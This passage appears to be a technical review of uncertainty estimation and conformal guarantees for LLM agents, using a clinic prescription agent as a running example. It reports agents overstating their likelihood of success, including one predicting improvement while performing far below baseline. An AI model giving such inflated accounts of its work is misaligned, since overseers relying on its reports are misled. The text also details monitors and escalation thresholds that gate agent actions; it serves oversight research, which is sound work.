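An agent that works through a task in many steps creates much of its own context. Suppose the clinic replaces its renewal system with an agent that opens the patient's record, looks up blood tests, checks for drug interactions, messages the patient and sends the prescription. If it opens the wrong record, every later step starts from a situation that a more careful agent would have avoided. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), points out that the agent's own actions then cause the distribution shift. Conformal methods for time series address a related problem, but according to the survey nobody has studied how well they work for agents.

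### Steps and whole tasks

Steps within a task are not exchangeable, because each depends on the ones before it. Applying split conformal prediction separately at each step therefore gives no guarantee for the whole task. Even if coverage were 95% at every step and misses were independent, all the prediction sets in a 20-step task would contain the right action only 36% of the time. Without assuming independence, the worst case is the sum of the miss rates, so a 95% guarantee for the whole task would need 99.75% coverage at each step.

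It is also hard to say what the right action is. Hathidara (2026) notes in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that long tasks usually allow several routes to the goal, so only the final outcome can serve as a label. This makes labels scarce. A hundred 30-step tasks contain 3,000 steps but only 100 outcomes. An overseer most needs to know how likely the whole task is to succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

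### How agents judge their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task description alone or after seeing the finished patch. It could read the code but not run it.

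| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Gemini had the widest gap after the work, at 55 points, and its predictions before the work were even further off, averaging 99%. Seeing the patch seems to have made the ranking slightly worse for all three models, though with 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. Before one task involving a web browser's dark mode, an agent predicted a 45% chance of success because it couldn't look up the exact name of a setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewing agent predicted 82%, but the patch failed.

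The models became less confident as they worked, but not in a useful way. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell slightly more in tasks that succeeded than in tasks that failed.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered confidence about equally for good and bad patches, so it didn't improve how well confidence ranked them. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed outcomes, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 without a new prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled confidence was probably close to 35% for most patches, so it would hardly help anyone choose which ones to review.

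In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones much better at the end of a task than earlier. They gave five open models 646 difficult questions to research on the web and had them state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded, and neither stated confidence nor token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

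The agents often changed direction, which helps explain the late improvement. On one of the three benchmarks, they abandoned their line of search at least once in 87% of attempts. Confidence halfway through may therefore refer to an approach that the agent later drops. On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a computer, they changed direction less often, and the AUROC halfway through was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, which makes it harder to start again.

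These agents ranked their finished command-line work fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87, so the near-chance results of Kaddour and colleagues don't apply to all programming tasks. One possible reason is that the reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study had not done the work and could not run the code.

Even when agents' confidence ranks their answers well, a fixed cut-off can miss many errors if the confidence is too high overall. Flagging answers with confidence below 90% at the end of the web research caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged answers were wrong. Given a failure rate of 62%, these averages imply that an operator would escalate about 54% of the answers, and that roughly a third of the rest would be wrong.

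Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its confidence is low, which worked better than intervening midway for a comparable number of steps. That suits web research, but the clinic can't restart a task after the agent has sent the prescription. It would have to ask for the agent's confidence just before the agent sends the prescription, when the rest of the task is done.

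Agents can remain optimistic despite poor results. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, one agent predicted that its results would improve as its long jobs continued, but its final performance was 50 times below the baseline. Stronger models will narrow the gap between confidence and success by succeeding more often, but they won't necessarily get better at ranking likely successes above likely failures.

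### Training confidence on the final outcome

Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state, with each action, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. During training, the agent attempted each task six times, and Hathidara labeled every step with the outcome of its attempt. The confidence was trained with the Brier reward, as in RLCR.

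All six attempts start from the same description, so the best confidence to report at the first step is the agent's success rate on that task. Later, the attempts diverge, and the agent can get more reward by raising its confidence in those going well and lowering it in the others.

Hathidara tested four versions of this reward, and ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing task success. Hathidara acknowledges that much of that improvement came from learning the base rate. Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts took more steps. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, so over all steps they did little better than that constant.

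One version of the reward also favoured confidence that was too high. It included an extra term, 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the stated confidence, to keep the agent from stating only 0% or 100%. This made (*p* + 0.2)/1.4 the best confidence to state for an attempt with a chance *p* of success. The agent could therefore never gain by stating less than about 14%, even on a task it had no chance of completing. Its average confidence of 16% is consistent with this.

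Over the first three steps, ranking improved somewhat, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared confidence between tasks and between attempts at the same task. Between tasks, AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one version's gain was statistically clear. Between attempts at the same task, AUROC did not change reliably from 0.61.

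Hathidara concludes that the agent learned which tasks it fails, but not which attempts. The comparison of attempts relied on only 7 to 13 tasks, so it could have missed a modest gain. Training did help the agent recognise hard tasks earlier. Before training, it stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. After training, its confidence at the first step ranked tasks better than chance.

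This was a small gain for an overseer. When Hathidara selected the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the agent succeeded on 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% after. There was little room to improve, because the agent succeeded on only 20% of all tasks, so even a perfect selection of half could not exceed 40%. Over whole attempts, counting steps predicted failure better than the trained agents' confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 against 0.74 to 0.80. The clinic could therefore escalate any task that takes unusually many steps, without training anything.

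Hathidara also describes a transfer to TextWorld, a set of text-based games, but the agent was retrained there. The method can therefore be used in another environment, though the result doesn't show that confidence learned in ALFWorld remains reliable elsewhere. The base rate the agent learned in ALFWorld would be wrong for much easier or harder tasks. In TextWorld, the agent got better at telling apart attempts at the same task in the first few steps, but a control trained without the calibration reward did no worse.

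### Confidence from the record of a finished task

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) did test transfer in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), leaves the agent unchanged and examines the record of its run after it finishes. HTC computes 48 statistics, mostly from the token probabilities, such as how they change between steps and how much they vary within the first and last steps. A logistic regression then turns these statistics into a probability that the agent succeeded. This model is simple enough to train on a few hundred labelled tasks.

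The table compares a calibrator trained on the test dataset itself with one transferred from another dataset.

| Transferred from | Tested on | ECE, trained there | ECE, transferred | AUROC, trained there | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
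| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

HTC transfers without retraining between some pairs of datasets but fails badly between others, though Zhang and colleagues say that it can be applied across domains. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the transferred calibrator ranked answers as well as one trained on that dataset, but its ECE was 16 times higher. The calibrator trained on the exam had a Brier score of 0.09, which suggests that the agent was right on only about one question in ten. The transferred calibrator was therefore probably overconfident, with its confidence still matched to the success rate on easier questions. A modest number of labelled tasks could correct that, since the ranking was unharmed.

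Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself, but its Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.65 against 0.69) were worse. Stating 50% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than the general calibrator's.

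Many operators could not use HTC. Most commercial services don't provide the necessary access to the model, and operators often lack labelled records of whole tasks (Matsnev, 2026, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*). They can still ask the agent for its confidence, but this has the problems described above.

### Conformal limits on failed tasks

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, make the whole task the unit of calibration. The steps within a task can then depend on each other in any way, as long as past and future tasks are exchangeable. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, based for example on how well a retrieved document supports the answer or whether a tool returned an error. The method combines these scores into

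task risk = 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂) … (1 − *S*ₜ)

Three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 give a task risk of 0.32. If the risk is above a threshold, the system tries again, uses a safer tool or passes the task to a person. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that cases where the system accepts a task that fails make up at most a chosen share of all cases.

ToolChain-CRC counts a task as failed if any step failed, even if the final answer looks right. Suppose the clinic's system accepts a wrong decision in 4% of tasks, and in another 6% it accepts a right decision based on another patient's blood test. ToolChain-CRC would count 10% of tasks as failures, while a rule calibrated only on final decisions would count 4%.

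The exact guarantee no longer applies if a search index gets worse or a tool changes. ToolChain-CRC then gives more weight to calibration tasks that resemble the current ones. Opoku and Banahene prove an approximate guarantee for this case. The failure rate can exceed its target by the distance between the current tasks and the weighted calibration tasks, multiplied by how quickly risk can change with distance. The proof also requires a safety margin in calibration of

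√(ln(*m*/δ) / 2*n*)

where *m* is the number of candidate thresholds, *n* is the effective sample size and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

The researchers' most realistic test used a scripted agent, with no language model, that retrieved passages of text and sometimes called a counting tool. After calibration, they made retrieval harder and added more tasks that needed the tool. With calibration on final answers only, the system accepted tasks that failed in 35.5% of cases, against a target of 8%. The figure was 22.9% with a fixed threshold for whole tasks and 5.5% with the full method. The correction for drift was needed to meet the target here, although a fixed threshold for whole tasks was enough in most of the other tests.

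The full method intervened in 86% of tasks, and about 40% of those it accepted still failed. This was because of how the limit on failures was defined, not because the method ranked tasks badly. Retrieval failed in 91% of tasks, so at most 9% could succeed, and the method accepted nearly all of those. But the limit also let it accept failures amounting to 8% of all tasks, almost as many as could succeed. A limit defined as a share of all tasks therefore allows a high failure rate among accepted tasks when the agent rarely succeeds.

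The theorem did not guarantee the 5.5% either. The effective sample size was 321, so with a δ of 5% and more than three candidate thresholds, the safety margin alone would exceed the 8% target. In a separate test of the drift estimate, the typical allowance was 67.5 percentage points. Opoku and Banahene sensibly describe it as a warning that the calibration data no longer match rather than as a certificate.

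ToolChain-CRC can also raise an alarm partway through a task. The theorem behind the alarm limits how often it goes off when risk is acceptable, but not how many failures it misses.

### Conformal limits on harmful actions

Some actions, such as sending money to the wrong person, do harm as soon as the agent takes them. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks every action a phone agent proposes before the agent takes it. One model, the Guardian, estimates the risk of the proposed tap, swipe or typed text on the current screen. If the estimate is above a conformal threshold, another model decides whether to stop, ask the user to confirm or have the agent reconsider.

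If actions are exchangeable, the guarantee limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. Feng and colleagues also describe it as a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports.

With a limit of 5%, CORA let 90.0% of 1,075 held-out actions go ahead, and 2.4% were both harmful and executed. A fixed risk threshold of 0.9 let 89.0% go ahead, with 1.9% harmful and executed. CORA executed ten more actions, six of which were harmful, because the conformal rule chooses the loosest threshold that stays within the limit. An overseer who wouldn't accept six more harmful actions in exchange for four more harmless ones would need to set a lower limit.

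The limit also applies to each action rather than to each task. If 2.4% of actions were harmful and executed, independently of one another, 39% of 20-action tasks would include at least one. Harmful actions probably cluster in fewer tasks than that, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this. Limiting the share of such tasks to 5% without assuming anything about clustering would require a limit of 0.25% per action. CORA would then need at least 399 calibration actions, and with exactly 399 it could not execute any harmful ones among them.

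To account for distribution shift, CORA can weight each calibration action by how much more common its app is in deployment than in the calibration data. This doesn't help when an agent reaches unfamiliar screens in a familiar app. Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful tasks that they wrote separately from the calibration data. Harmful actions went ahead in 4.4% of steps with CORA and 3.6% with the AutoGLM agent alone. But CORA let 80% of steps go ahead instead of 44%, so harmful actions made up a slightly smaller share of those executed, 5.3% against 6.4%.

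The paper calls the share of steps that go ahead the "goal achievement rate", although this rate does not measure whether the agent achieved the user's goal. A test that did measure this had only 20 tasks, and the agent completed eight with CORA and six without it.

The false alarm rate varied much more between datasets. CORA intervened in only 0.4% of steps on a matching set of harmless tasks but flagged 54% of the safe cases in MobileRisk, an existing benchmark, which is more than an overseer who planned for the lower rate could handle.

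### Limited time for review

Suppose the clinic's agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and the physicians have time to review 200. Any score that ranks tasks by risk can be used to pick the 200 riskiest, even if it is poorly calibrated. HTC can rank tasks once the agent has finished them, and outcome-trained confidence can rank them from the first step. But the physicians can't tell from either score whether the other 800 are safe enough to leave unreviewed.

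A conformal threshold instead limits the errors, escalating as many cases as necessary. ToolChain-CRC would intervene in 864 of the 1,000 tasks if it intervened at the same rate as in its hardest test. Automatic retries might resolve some of these, but probably not enough to leave only 200 for the physicians. If the clinic then loosened the threshold to clear the queue, it would lose the guarantee just when the agent was failing most. The clinic would do better to look for the cause of the failures and give the agent fewer tasks until it is found.

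Some of these cases don't need a physician. Matsnev has the agent report its confidence in the next action separately from its doubt about whether the request is complete. When that doubt is high, the agent asks the user. Matsnev tested this on a version of ALFWorld in which half the tasks lacked necessary details. Averaged over five models, the F1 score for asking, which penalises both missed and needless questions, was 73% higher than when the agent reported a single confidence score. In the clinic, the agent could ask a patient which dose they take, leaving physicians more time for medical decisions.

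### When labels arrive late

Adaptive conformal inference can correct a threshold under any kind of shift if the correct answers keep arriving. For agents, how long those answers take to arrive depends on the task. Tests can check software within minutes, but the harm from a wrong prescription may take weeks to appear.

Suppose the clinic handles 50 cases a day and learns each outcome after 20 working days, so 1,000 cases are always awaiting a label. A shift then raises the share of prediction sets that miss the right answer from 10% to 30%. The first 1,000 cases after the shift still use the old error level, so there are about 200 extra misses.

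When the labels start to arrive, each lowers the error level by 0.002 on average, with a step size of 0.01. After 50 labels, the level has fallen from 0.1 to zero, and the clinic escalates every case. About 950 labels from the bad period have yet to arrive, and they push the level down to −1.9. After that, each new label raises it by only 0.001, so the clinic would escalate every case for about 57 working days, long after it had seen the problem.

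*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this overshoot, which occurs because the system makes many predictions before labels show the effect of a correction. Its methods average labels that arrive together, so a day's labels would move the clinic's threshold by one step instead of 50. This reduces the overshoot but makes the threshold slower to react.

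Long-run guarantees can still hold when labels arrive late, but they are weaker. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows labels to arrive up to *D* cases late and multiplies the step-size terms in its bounds by *D*. The same change to the bound for adaptive conformal inference would allow the clinic's miss rate to be up to about nine percentage points above its target after 10,000 cases, compared with less than one point if labels arrived immediately.

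*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes another solution, which divides the cases among several copies of the method so that each copy receives the label for its last case before its next case arrives. The clinic would need 1,000 copies, and after 10,000 cases each would have handled only ten.

The effect of late labels also depends on why they are late. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that late labels don't invalidate one kind of running statistical check if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. The clinic can't assume this, because a patient who reacts badly to a drug may call the next day, while a patient who is fine may never report back. The first labels to arrive would then make the agent look worse than it is. Harm that nobody connects to the prescription would have the opposite effect.

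Physicians can produce some labels sooner by reviewing a random sample of the agent's unsupervised decisions. Ten reviews a day would give 50 labels in a five-day week. They would expect to find about five errors if 10% of the decisions were wrong, and about 15 if 30% were wrong. The clinic would probably notice a rise from 10% to 30% within a week instead of a month, but it would need several hundred reviews to detect a rise from 10% to 15% reliably.
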